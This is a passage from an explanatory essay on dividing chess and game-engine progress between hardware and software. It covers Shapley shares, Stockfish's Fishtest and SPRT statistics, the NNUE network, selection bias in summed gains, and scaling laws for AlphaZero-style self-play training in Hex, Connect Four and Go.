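Hardware then adds points at a rate of 1/t and software at a rate of 1, so hardware contributes twice as much as software at t = ½ and a quarter as much at t = 4. The constants are arbitrary, so we cannot use the formula to date the change in chess. But under these assumptions, hardware's share of the gains changes over time even though programmers and chip makers keep up the same pace throughout.

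### The order of upgrading

Two programs and two machines make four combinations. The ratings below are invented.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2600 |
| New program | 2650 | 3100 |

The two upgrades together add 700 points, but the share credited to each depends on which comes first. If the new machine comes first, it adds 200 points and the new program then adds 500, so software gets 71 per cent of the credit. If the program comes first, it adds 250 points and the machine then adds 450, so hardware gets 64 per cent. In either order, 250 of the 700 points require both upgrades.

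Hyatt estimated the value of hardware for Crafty with the old program and measured the value of software on modern machines, as Hippke did for Rebel. Any rating points that required both upgrades therefore counted as software gains. If many points required both, installing the new program first would have raised hardware's share of Crafty's progress above two thirds. Neither comparison includes a rating for the new program on the old machine, so the size of this effect is unknown.

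In *Hardware vs Software*, Don argued that null-move search and late move reductions help only when a program searches deeply enough, and that it was therefore unclear whether to credit the hardware or the software. At the time, he thought hardware was by far the larger cause. Blass believed that both methods would have worked on older machines too, at least in slow games. Michiguel, another contributor, answered "Neither!" and called the gain a synergistic effect.

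The usual way to divide such a gain is the Shapley value, which gives each cause its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the causes. In the invented table, hardware gets (200 + 450)/2 = 325 points and software gets (250 + 500)/2 = 375, or 46 and 54 per cent. Each share equals what the cause adds alone plus half of the 250 points that need both.

With two causes, the difference between the Shapley shares equals the difference between the ratings of the two mixed combinations. In this example, 2650 − 2600 = 50 points, the same as 375 − 325. To find out which upgrade deserves more credit by this measure, a tester therefore only needs to compare the old program on the new machine with the new program on the old machine. The data for Stockfish 3 and 13 come close to such a test. CCRL sets its time limits by the same 2013 processor that Hippke chose, so the new program adds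 roughly 379 points on the old chip, while the new chip adds 189 points with the old program. Software is ahead by 190 points, whatever the unmeasured fourth rating is.

The exact shares still depend on how one lists the causes. Suppose that the extra 250 points require the new program, a faster processor and more memory, and that processor and memory count as separate causes. Each of the three then gets a third of the 250 points, which gives hardware a total of 200 + 167 = 367 and software 250 + 83 = 333. Hardware's share rises from 46 to 52 per cent, although the ratings in the table have not changed.

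The average also does not predict what would have happened if computers had stopped getting faster. Without fast machines, developers might have written a weaker program for the lower left cell, and averaging over orders cannot give that program's rating.

### Solvers for logic and optimisation

Programs that solve mathematical problems are easier to compare than game engines, because their users measure performance in time, which doesn't depend on opponents or a rating pool. A SAT solver, for example, takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make it true by setting each variable to true or false. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, compares solvers about 20 years old on new computers with modern solvers on computers about 20 years old. The paper concludes that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.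 This comparison shows which upgrade helped more without having to divide up any gain that requires both new hardware and new algorithms.

Thorsten Koch and colleagues, in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), studied programs that find the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Companies use these programs for tasks such as scheduling and planning delivery routes. In a linear problem the variables can take any value that meets the constraints, while in a mixed-integer problem some must also be whole numbers. They estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster and that better algorithms had added a factor of about 9 for linear problems and 50 for mixed-integer ones. Multiplying these factors gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 42 per cent of the speed-up for linear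 problems and 57 per cent for mixed-integer ones.

Individual problems vary very widely around these averages. The averages also leave out problems that a modern solver finishes in seconds but an old one cannot finish in any reasonable time, because no finite speedup factor describes them. Koch and colleagues say that their figures considerably understate algorithmic progress for this reason. Comparing Fritz with the 2015 level raises the same difficulty. In both fields, the measured share of progress due to software depends on how many tasks the tester includes that the old program cannot do.

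### Memory, training and testing

Extra memory cannot explain Zhukov's result, because he gave Stockfish only 8 MB for its table of stored positions and Fruit 256 MB. The Rebel match is less clear, because both programs had 128 MB, which was possible but uncommon on machines of Rebel's time. Hippke believed that table size changes the rating by only a few points, but Stockfish lost 48 to 95 points when its developers cut the table to 1 MB. A faithful simulation of the Pentium would have to restrict the memory as well as the thinking time.

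Older computers impose even tighter limits. Thorsten Czub, who posts as mclane, proposed that today's programmers try to beat Ed Schröder's early-1990s chess computer on the same hardware, a 5 MHz 6502 processor with 64 KB for the program and 8 KB of working memory. He argued that if modern methods do not fit, the progress may be due to hardware. De Man replied that by this standard programmers had made no progress since 1948, when Alan Turing had no suitable machine at all. Modern programmers might also lose on the 6502 only because few people still write programs for it. For ordinary old PCs, Hippke notes that Stockfish 8 needs recompiling for older instruction sets and might run several times faster on them with extra work. In a 2025 message, Zhukov quoted a poster who mentioned Stockfish 6 running on a 386 processor at about 1,000 nodes a second and doubted whether current versions would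 run on such machines at all.

Neural networks are the hardest part of a modern program to remove from the comparison. One reader of Christiano's proposal gave the example of KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core even when it runs its network only once per move. Older programs could not reach that level on large clusters. Measured by the compute used during play, this is an immense software gain. But nobody could have trained such a network on the computers of 20 years earlier, so the reader attributed most of the gain to new hardware. A swapped-machine match starts with the network already trained and counts it as software.

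Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because it has no neural network, so none of its strength comes from training compute. Its search and evaluation still benefited from compute spent on testing. Stockfish 13, which played Rebel, benefited from both kinds of compute. Part of its 941-point lead comes from its network, but we can't tell from the match how much.

Kominek considered Stockfish's advantage at low node counts a software gain, but he did not think anyone could fully separate its causes. He wrote in November 2025 that better machines make new programs possible, and he called the relation a causal loop. Stockfish's developers use what is in effect a supercomputer to build a program that people run mostly on laptops, desktops and phones. Kominek argued that today's Stockfish would not exist if its developers had been limited to the computing power of iPhones.

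## Tests of single changes to a program

Stockfish 13 differs from Stockfish 3 by hundreds of code changes, and a match between the two versions measures only the combined effect of those changes. To measure one change, programmers play the engine against an identical copy without that change, using the same machines, openings and time limits. Few changes raise the rating by more than a point or two, so Stockfish's developers need Fishtest, a volunteer network they have used since 2013, to play enough games to detect the difference.

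### One change on Fishtest

In May 2025 a developer proposed making one of the penalties in Stockfish's search depend partly on depth. *Stockfish*, a log of code changes on the Open Chess forum, records the result, and Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives the steps for any such proposal. The developer edits a public copy of the code and runs a benchmark, which counts the nodes the edited program visits on a fixed set of positions. This count, which was 2,251,724 for the May 2025 change, serves as a signature that identifies the program. The developer then submits the code, the signature and a short description to Fishtest, where each test may contain only one idea.

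According to Stockfish's notes on the network, each volunteer's computer downloads an opening book, a program that manages games, and the source code of both versions. It compiles the two engines, plays a batch of games and uploads the results. The server adds up the results from all the machines and stops the test once they are conclusive. It also compares each machine's results with the average to catch any that look abnormal.

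The changed program first plays short games. If it passes, it plays a second match with six times as much time, which is meant to catch changes that help only in fast play.

| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Time per side | 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | 60 seconds + 0.6 per move |
| Games | 31,648 | 177,720 |
| Wins | 8,358 | 45,524 |
| Losses | 8,050 | 44,920 |
| Draws | 15,240 | 87,276 |
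| Gain in Elo | 3.38 | 1.18 |

According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, a short game takes about half a minute and a long one about three minutes. A single processor core would have needed 11 days for the first match and just over a year for the second. After the change passed both tests, the developer asked the maintainers to add it to Stockfish, and they did. The maintainers can refuse a change that has passed, for example because it makes the code too complicated for the strength it adds.

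### Why small gains need so many games

Between nearly equal engines, a lead of D rating points raises the expected score by about D/695. A gain of 2 points therefore raises it from 0.5 to 0.5029. If 36 per cent of games end in draws, the result of one game has a standard deviation of √(0.64/4) = 0.4, so the average over n independent games has a standard error of 0.4/√n. The 2-point gain equals two standard errors when

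n = (2 × 0.4 × 695 / 2)² = 278² ≈ 77,000

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games, so a gain of 1 point needs about 309,000, while a gain of 20 points needs fewer than 800. Even with 77,000 games, the measured gain from a change worth exactly 2 points would be less than two standard errors half the time.

Fishtest reduces these numbers by scoring the two colour-reversed games from each opening as a pair. Because the openings favour one side, the two results tend to cancel. In the short match, the new version's scores from its 15,824 pairs were:

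| Points from the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 78 | 3,596 | 8,182 | 3,876 | 92 |

The new version won 26 per cent of its games. If the two games in a pair had been independent, it would have won both in about 1,100 pairs, but it did so in only 92. Much of the variation between single games came from the opening, which has nothing to do with the change. Counting results by pair removes that variation. In the short match, the variance per game falls from 0.130 to 0.064, which halves the number of games needed. In the long match, it falls by 56 per cent. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* gives this saving as the reason for using five possible pair results instead of the three possible game results.

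### When to stop a match

Testing every change with a fixed number of games wastes many games on changes that are plainly bad. Stopping as soon as the new version is two standard errors ahead is unreliable, because a worthless change will eventually cross that line if the tester checks often enough. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets testers check after every game without raising the error rate.

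The tester begins with two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. Suppose again that 36 per cent of games end in draws under both hypotheses. If the change gains nothing, the new version wins 32 per cent of games and loses 32 per cent. If the change gains 2 points, the new version wins 32.29 per cent and loses 31.71 per cent.

After each game, the program updates a running total, the log-likelihood ratio. A win is 32.29/32 = 1.009 times as likely if the change gains 2 points as if it gains none, so it adds ln 1.009, or about 0.009, to the total. A loss subtracts about 0.009, and a draw leaves the total unchanged. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the source code of a program for engine matches, contains this calculation.

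The match stops when the total leaves a fixed range. For error rates of 5 per cent, the upper limit is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. The change passes at this limit, where the results are 19 times as likely if it gains 2 points as they are if it gains nothing. It fails at −2.94, where the results are 19 times as likely if it gains nothing. Each win adds only 0.009 to the total, so the new version needs over 300 more wins than losses to pass.

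Fishtest uses a version of this test that works with pairs and with normalised Elo, which divides the lead by the spread of the results. If s is the average score and σ the standard deviation per game calculated from pairs, the normalised gain is

e = 347.4 × (s − ½)/σ

A test with given hypotheses then takes about the same number of games whatever the openings or the share of draws. For the short match of May 2025, s was 0.50487 and σ was 0.254, so e was 6.66. The change had to distinguish itself between hypotheses of 0 and 2 on this scale, which in that match corresponded to 0 and about 1 ordinary Elo point. For small gains, the log-likelihood ratio after n games is approximately

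LLR ≈ n × (e₁ − e₀) × (e − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 120,700

where e₀ and e₁ are the two hypotheses and 120,700 is 347.4 squared. This gives 31,648 × 2 × (6.66 − 1)/120,700 = 2.97, the value in the log. The long match had hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5. There the normalised gain was only 2.50, so the total took 177,720 games to reach 2.95.

A test can run very long if the true gain lies halfway between the hypotheses. The total then has no tendency to rise or fall, and the formula gives an average match length of about 260,000 games. The next table uses the same approximation to give the chance of passing for a change with the same normalised gain at both time limits.

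| True normalised gain | Passes short games | Passes long games | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |

Very few worthless changes pass both matches, but most changes with a normalised gain of 1 also fail. Gary Linscott, who set up Fishtest, wrote in *sprt and margin of error* that Fishtest's settings suit small improvements and that he would choose others for changes worth 60 or 70 points. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* reports that programmers of weaker engines, which are easier to improve, commonly test a gain of 0 against a gain of 5 or 10.

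Repeated attempts make a worthless change more likely to pass Stockfish's tests. The rules allow about four or five attempts at one idea, and with five attempts a worthless change has a 23 per cent chance of passing the short match at least once, though it would still have to pass the long match.

Some changes come from automatic tuning rather than from an idea about chess. Fishtest can tune numbers in the code by playing two-game matches between a copy of the program in which a number is slightly higher and one in which it is slightly lower. After each match, it moves the number a little towards the winner's value. Over thousands of matches, the random movements largely cancel out and the useful ones accumulate. The tuned numbers then go through the same two tests as any other change.

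### Removing parts of an engine

Testers can also measure the value of an existing feature by removing it and playing the reduced engine against the full one. The reduced engine's rating deficit is the feature's value in that version of the program.

Robert Hyatt tested single changes to Crafty's search. In the forum exchange with Don, michiguel and others about hardware and software, he said from memory that removing the check extension, which makes the program search a line one ply deeper after a check, lowered its rating by 20 to 30 points. He also turned off razoring and futility pruning, two methods that stop the search of lines in which a side has fallen too far behind, and found that they added very little. The measurements he quoted there were for lesser methods than null-move search and late move reductions, which he said most programmers would rank first and second among the advances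 in search.

Null-move search and late move reductions are hard to value separately because both save work on unpromising moves. If a programmer deletes one, the other still prevents some of the wasted search. Deleting either one alone could therefore lower the engine's rating only modestly, even if deleting both would lower it severely. Adding the two losses would then understate the methods' combined contribution. If each method instead made the other more useful, the sum would overstate it.

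Stockfish's developers have repeated one such measurement across ten versions. Endgame tablebases are files that give the perfect result for every position with few pieces. In short games, access to the tables for up to six pieces was worth the following number of points, with errors of about 1.5 points either way:

| Stockfish version | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
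| Value of tablebases | 14.5 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 2.7 |

The files gave the same perfect answers throughout. Their value fell because the rest of the program improved. The sharpest drop came with version 12, the first to use a neural network.

### The neural network of 2020

Yu Nasu introduced the design of that network for shogi in 2018, and Motohiro Isozaki's engine YaneuraOu was the first to use it. Nasu built on an idea from Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza, which scored each piece by its square and the king's position. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed as a Japanese pun.

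A large network takes far longer to score a position than a handwritten formula. Successive positions in a search differ by only a move, and Nasu's design uses this to avoid most of the work.

The network has one input for every combination of a king's square, a type of piece other than a king, and that piece's square. There are 10 such types, counting the colours separately, so there are 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. At most 30 are on at a time, because a position has no more than 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has its own list of weights, 256 numbers long in the first chess version, and the first layer adds up the lists for the inputs that are on.

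Suppose for simplicity that the lists have only two numbers and that the total for a position is (40, 12). A knight moves from g1 to f3. If the list for a knight on g1 is (3, −1) and the list for a knight on f3 is (5, 2), the program subtracts the first and adds the second:

(40, 12) − (3, −1) + (5, 2) = (42, 15)

The program can update a total after a move without looking at the other pieces. With 30 pieces and lists of 256 numbers, a full calculation takes 7,680 additions, while this update takes 512 additions and subtractions. A capture requires subtracting one more list. The network keeps separate totals from White's and Black's points of view, each based on that side's king. When a king moves, all the inputs on its side change, so the program has to recalculate that total in full.

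The totals then pass through three much smaller layers, which produce a single score. These layers need a full calculation for every position, but they are small and use 8-bit whole numbers, which an ordinary processor can multiply many at a time.

In 2023, Stockfish's developers measured the value of the updating method by switching it off. The engine's speed fell from 1.29 million nodes a second to 0.70 million, and its rating in long games fell by 68 points, plus or minus 9.5. Both versions used the same network and would have scored any position identically, so the whole loss came from slower calculation.

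Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, had brought the design to chess in early 2020 with an experimental version of Stockfish. It searched about half as many nodes per second as the ordinary version but played better. The developers merged the network into the main program on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 short games, the version with the network led the version with the handwritten evaluation by 92.8 rating points (±2.1). In 40,000 longer games on eight threads, it led by 89.5. According to Chess Programming Wiki, the engine's rating also rose sharply after the merge in the developers' regression tests that month, which were long matches against an older release.

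Stockfish 12, which followed in September, had a larger reported gain of 130 points over Stockfish 11. In a later tournament of very fast games between Stockfish versions, the gap was 174 points with lopsided openings and 217 with one of the more balanced sets. In their announcement, the developers credited the network "and associated tuning of the engine as a whole". The 93 points measured at the merge are therefore a better estimate of the effect of replacing one evaluation with the other. That estimate includes the effect of the computing used to train the network, because the test compared finished programs. It also depends on the volunteers' hardware. The developers warn in their notes on Fishtest that the network's lead over the old evaluation grows when more of the machines have processors with newer instructions for handling many numbers at once.

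At first, Stockfish kept its handwritten evaluation for some positions and used the network for the rest. The developers removed the handwritten code in July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. Stockfish could not have played sensible chess without that code in 2019, but by 2023 the network had replaced its function, so the developers could delete the code and still release a stronger engine.

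### The latest releases

Stockfish's developers announce the gain of each release over an earlier one, usually as a maximum.

| Release | Compared with | Gain in Elo, up to | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 15 | 50 | Newer network design |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 16 | 27 | Two network updates, handwritten evaluation removed |
| Stockfish 17 | 16 | 46 | More complete lines of play when it announces mate |
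| Stockfish 17.1 | 17 | 20 | Support for more threads and processors, tablebase fixes |
| Stockfish 18 | 17 | 46 | Network inputs for threats, refined search |
| Stockfish 19 | 18 | 44 | Network inputs for pairs of pawns, new training methods |

In version 18, the network's threat inputs directly encode which pieces are under attack. That version's refined search also corrects evaluations during play, using patterns from the positions already searched. The developers trained the network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

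For version 19, the developers removed some redundant threat inputs and added the pawn pairs. They also trained the network with its numbers rounded to small whole numbers, as they are in play. Since version 16.1, the engine had used a second, smaller network for some positions. The developers removed it because it had played some positions badly, and reported that this made the engine stronger. They have not said how many of the 44 points came from each change.

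A release's apparent gain also depends on the length of the games. The developers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 under four sets of conditions, then repeated the matches, giving the older version up to eight times as much time.

| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of version 17, lopsided openings | 165 | 164 |
| Lead of version 17, more balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Extra time version 14 needs to draw level | about 6 times | about 16 times |

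The factor of 16 is an extrapolation, because in long games version 14 still trailed when it had eight times as much time. With balanced openings, version 17's Elo lead is a third smaller in long games than in short ones, but version 14 needs a much larger increase in time to close it. The newer version's advantage therefore shrinks in longer games when measured in rating points but grows when measured in computing time.

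### Why the gains do not add up

The announced gains of Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19, each over the previous main release, add up to 186 points. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports a direct match in which the development version of 1 September 2026, four days before the release of Stockfish 19, led Stockfish 15 by only 131 points, with an error of 13 either way, after 500 games. Different openings and time limits could account for part of the difference, and the developers' figures are maxima.

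The discrepancy is probably larger for single changes. For version 15, the developers of Stockfish tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about 200. They measured the new version's lead over version 14 at 36 points, an average of at most 0.18 points per change kept. The change of May 2025 had an estimated gain of 1.18 points in long games. If 31 of the roughly 200 changes had each gained that much, they would account for all 36 points.

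Selection explains part of this, because Stockfish's developers accept a change only after a good result, and good results come partly from luck. Fishtest is meant to sort good changes from bad ones, and Marco Costalba, one of the engine's founders, was happy to give up accuracy for that. Hyatt had objected that a search change worth 30 points in self-play may be worth only 5 against other engines. Costalba agreed in *Stockfish question*, but called this "a feature", because exaggerated differences make good changes easier to detect.

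In an invented example, a team tests many changes that each add exactly 0.5 points. It measures each gain with a standard error of 1 point and accepts changes with a measured gain of at least 1.5. It will accept about 16 per cent of them, with an average measured gain of 2.0 points, so ten accepted changes will seem to have added 20 points when they have added 5. The measurements are sound, and their average over all the changes would be close to 0.5. The bias arises because the team adds up only the gains of accepted changes.

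Among changes of equal value, those that happen to suit Fishtest's opening book are also more likely to pass, and they may do worse with another book. A regression test avoids most of the bias from lucky results, because the developers run it on the whole program after choosing the changes. But it cannot check the changes one by one. According to the developers, the difference between two successive regression results has an error of 2 to 3 points, which is more than most single changes are worth.

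Gains also depend on the time limit. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022) describes a set of tuned numbers that let the search extend many more lines. In short games the change lost about 14 points and failed its test after 4,968 games. A developer following the usual sequence would have discarded it then, but its author had expected the loss and tried longer games, where it gained 3.4 points, with an error of 1.8, over 30,000 games. It then passed a test at a still longer time limit.

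More recently, another set of tuned numbers passed two tests in very long games but measured −1.5 points in short ones, with an error of 1.5 (the counts are in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026)). The developers added it, which suggests that they now give priority to long games. Conversely, in November 2024 they removed a previously accepted change because it weakened the engine in very long games (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241113-1909* (2024)). A sum of gains from both short and long games has no clear meaning, since the same change may raise the rating at one length and lower it at the other.

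Many accepted changes are meant to make the code simpler and easier to improve, not to make the program stronger. For these changes, the test compares a normalised loss of 1.75 with a gain of 0.25. A simplification with no effect on strength passes each match about 90 per cent of the time, and one with a normalised loss of 1 passes about a third of the time.

In April 2025, a developer removed one of the tables that record which moves have worked well after earlier moves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025) reports 122,703 wins, 122,956 losses and 239,345 draws in the long match. The simplified program lost 253 more games than it won, but it still passed because a loss of about 0.2 ordinary Elo points was closer to the small gain the test permits than to the loss it is designed to reject. The error is almost half a point either way, so the removal may have weakened the program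 slightly or not at all. Fifty simplifications that each lowered the rating by 0.2 points would lower it by 10 points in total, and adding up the gains from successful changes would miss that loss.

The record of what was tested can also be wrong. In May 2026 the developers accepted a simplified formula in the search because two tests had passed, then removed it two days later. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) explains that the two tests had used different code. The version they added had passed in long games but failed in short ones.

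Even with perfect measurements, the sum could be wrong because changes affect one another. Fishtest runs many tests at once against the same version of Stockfish. If two changes correct the same weakness and both pass, the second adds less than it did in its test. The developers could restart all the other tests against the improved version after each success, but that would use far more of the volunteers' computing time.

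The tablebases show the same problem over a longer period. In short games with the developers' openings, they add about 3 points to Stockfish 15. This is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the two sides in the test differ only in their access to the tables. But a programmer who added the tablebases before the neural network would credit them with about 16 points. Two hundred changes can be added in more than 10^374 different orders, and many changes will be worth different amounts in different orders. The developers used only one of those orders, so their tests cannot determine a unique share of the total for any change.

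## Training experiments with neural-network engines

Stockfish's developers measured how many rating points their first neural network added, but their test did not account for the computation used to train it. This omission matters much more for engines that learn chess or Go entirely from their own games, because nearly all their knowledge of good play comes from training. Researchers have studied the effects of training by repeating it with more or less computation, or without one of the techniques, and playing the resulting engines against one another.

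### How self-play training works

Most such engines are based on AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017 as a single method for chess, shogi and Go. The program starts with the rules and almost no other knowledge of the games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

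AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta. It starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Q is the average score of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to the position before it. The constant c controls exploration. The network scores the new position, and the program adds this score to the averages of all the moves on the path.

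In the following invented example, c is 1.5 and the program has made 100 visits.

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.2 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The program visits move B next, even though A has a better average, because it has tried B less often than B's probability warrants. If the search stops here, the visits are split 80, 15 and 5 per cent. That split is usually a better guide to the moves than the network's own 60, 20 and 20, because the search has looked at the replies.

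The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

where z is the final result of the game, v is the network's prediction, π is each move's share of the visits and p is the network's probability for it. (A further term discourages large weights.) In the example, the second part of the error is 0.73. It would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The improved network guides the search in later games, which provide better targets for further training.

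The cycle works because an engine plays better with search than without it. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured a small chess network's rating at about 1,658 when it played the highest-probability move without search, and about 2,925 when it searched 1,000 times per move.

### Computation stored in a file

AlphaZero's chess network played 44 million training games in nine hours. DeepMind generated them on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, using a total of 45,000 TPU-hours. In matches, AlphaZero ran on only four TPUs, which would have needed 11,250 hours, or about 15 months, to generate the same number of games.

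The finished network is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file benefits from the earlier computation without repeating it. In a match between finished engines, the file counts as software, although a new file may be better only because its developers trained it for longer. An early network of the Go program KataGo took 513 days of computation on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000 such days.

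Adding training compute to playing compute does not give a unique answer either, because the training compute per game depends on how many games the network plays, which has no effect on how well it plays. With three hours of thinking time per game, AlphaZero's four TPUs provide 12 TPU-hours. If the network plays 1,000 games, its training adds 45 TPU-hours per game, almost four times as much. If it plays a million games, its training adds 0.045 TPU-hours per game.

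### Hex: training compute against playing compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far computation during training and computation during play can replace each other. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, because changing the board's size changes the game's difficulty. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and he saved 2,800 snapshots at various stages of training. The snapshots played about 700 million games against one another. The best ones matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

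For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. With little compute, these ratings were near the level of random play. They then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute until they levelled off at perfect play. This rate was the same on every board size, but each increase in size, for example from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Results from small boards predicted those from larger boards well.

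A slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute is 150 points per doubling, which gives the player with twice the compute an expected score of 70 per cent. Jones rounds this to two wins in three and compares it to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. He considers the resemblance suggestive, but possibly a coincidence.

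He then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. A network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the compute during play to reach the same rating. This trade-off stops at one position per move, because the search can't be made any smaller.

Because of this exchange rate, a comparison on equal hardware can make extra training compute look like better software. Suppose a tester receives two of Jones's players without knowing how he trained them. On the same machine, the first player needs 15 times as much computation per move to match the second. The tester would report a compute-equivalent gain of 15 from software, although both players came from the same training code and the gain came from training the second with ten times the compute.

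The exchange rate is between multiples of training and search computation, not absolute amounts. Searching for one move takes far less computation than a training run, so Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggests that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that may arise.

### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

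The 500 points are specific to Hex. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They used simple networks with layers of 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times with different random starting values. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until the players approached perfect play.

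Neumann and Gros describe the slope with an exponent α, where playing strength is proportional to compute raised to the power α. Multiplying α by 400 gives the rating gain for a tenfold increase in compute.

| Game | Exponent α | Points per tenfold training compute | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 150 |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 66 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 66 |
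| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 45 |

The result for Oware, an African game played with seeds in pits, is the least reliable. The largest networks played worse than smaller ones, so their training had failed, and the others were still improving. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the slope for Hex was more than twice as steep as for Connect Four. They suggest that the cause may be the game itself or the design of the networks, since Jones increased both the depth and the width of his networks, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

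These slopes also partly reflect the compute used during play. Neumann and Gros let every player search 300 times per move, regardless of network size. Larger networks need more computation per evaluation, so the players with the most training compute often used more compute during play as well. In a separate Connect Four test, they gave all players the same computation per move, so larger networks had to search less, and ratings rose with network size only up to a point. Chess engines play against a clock, so the network that makes the best use of a training budget may be too slow to be the best choice for a match.

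The best network size grew as training compute to the power of about 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network was about four times as large. Extending this trend to AlphaZero suggests that its network was up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it. Neumann and Gros warn that the trend may not apply to chess or Go, which are much larger games, or to AlphaZero's type of network. AlphaZero's network would still be too small under the lower exponent from Oware, but by much less.

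### KataGo with one technique removed

The experiments by Jones and by Neumann and Gros changed the amount of training but kept the method fixed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) changed the method. Wu's engine, KataGo, surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's approach, after 19 days on at most 28 V100 processors, or about 1.4 processor-years compared with ELF's 74. Wu also compared the number of network evaluations, adjusted for network size, which removes most differences in hardware, and again KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation. When both engines searched 1,600 times per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

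To find out where the saving came from, Wu trained further versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. The last column of the table shows how many times as long training takes without each technique. The version without global pooling, for example, used the equivalent of 2.5 billion full-sized network evaluations to reach a rating that the complete version reached with about 1.6 billion.

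| Technique left out | Points lost | Training takes longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration, with its bad moves removed from the targets | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling, which gives the network a summary of the whole board | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point on the board | 190 | 1.65 |
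| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 161 | 1.55 |

Predicting ownership helps because a game of Go gives the network only one result, a win or a loss, from which to learn about hundreds of positions. If the network lost because it misjudged one corner, the final ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was.

The six factors multiply to 9.1. The first four techniques could apply to many games and account for a factor of 3.6, while the last two depend on Go and account for 2.6. Wu considers 9.1 an underestimate because several techniques were becoming more useful when the short runs ended. No measurement explains the remaining factor of 5.5 between 9.1 and 50, though Wu attributes some of it to differences in infrastructure and implementation.

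Multiplying the factors also assumes that the techniques work independently. Wu did not report a run without any of the six, so some of the saving may depend on combinations of techniques, as with the removal of search methods from a chess engine. He reports only one run without each technique, so luck in training is another source of error. Still, the versions differed in known ways and had the same training budget, so comparing them gives much better evidence of a technique's value than comparing two engines from different teams.

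Training settings that work for one game may not work for another. To finish more games, KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and used only the thorough searches as training examples. Braun tried a similar scheme for chess, with 600 visits for the thorough searches and 150 for the quick ones. The quick searches took up 43 per cent of the search effort but did not provide main training examples for choosing moves. Because chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are easier to learn from, the additional games did not clearly make up for the lost training examples. Braun went back to searching every move equally.

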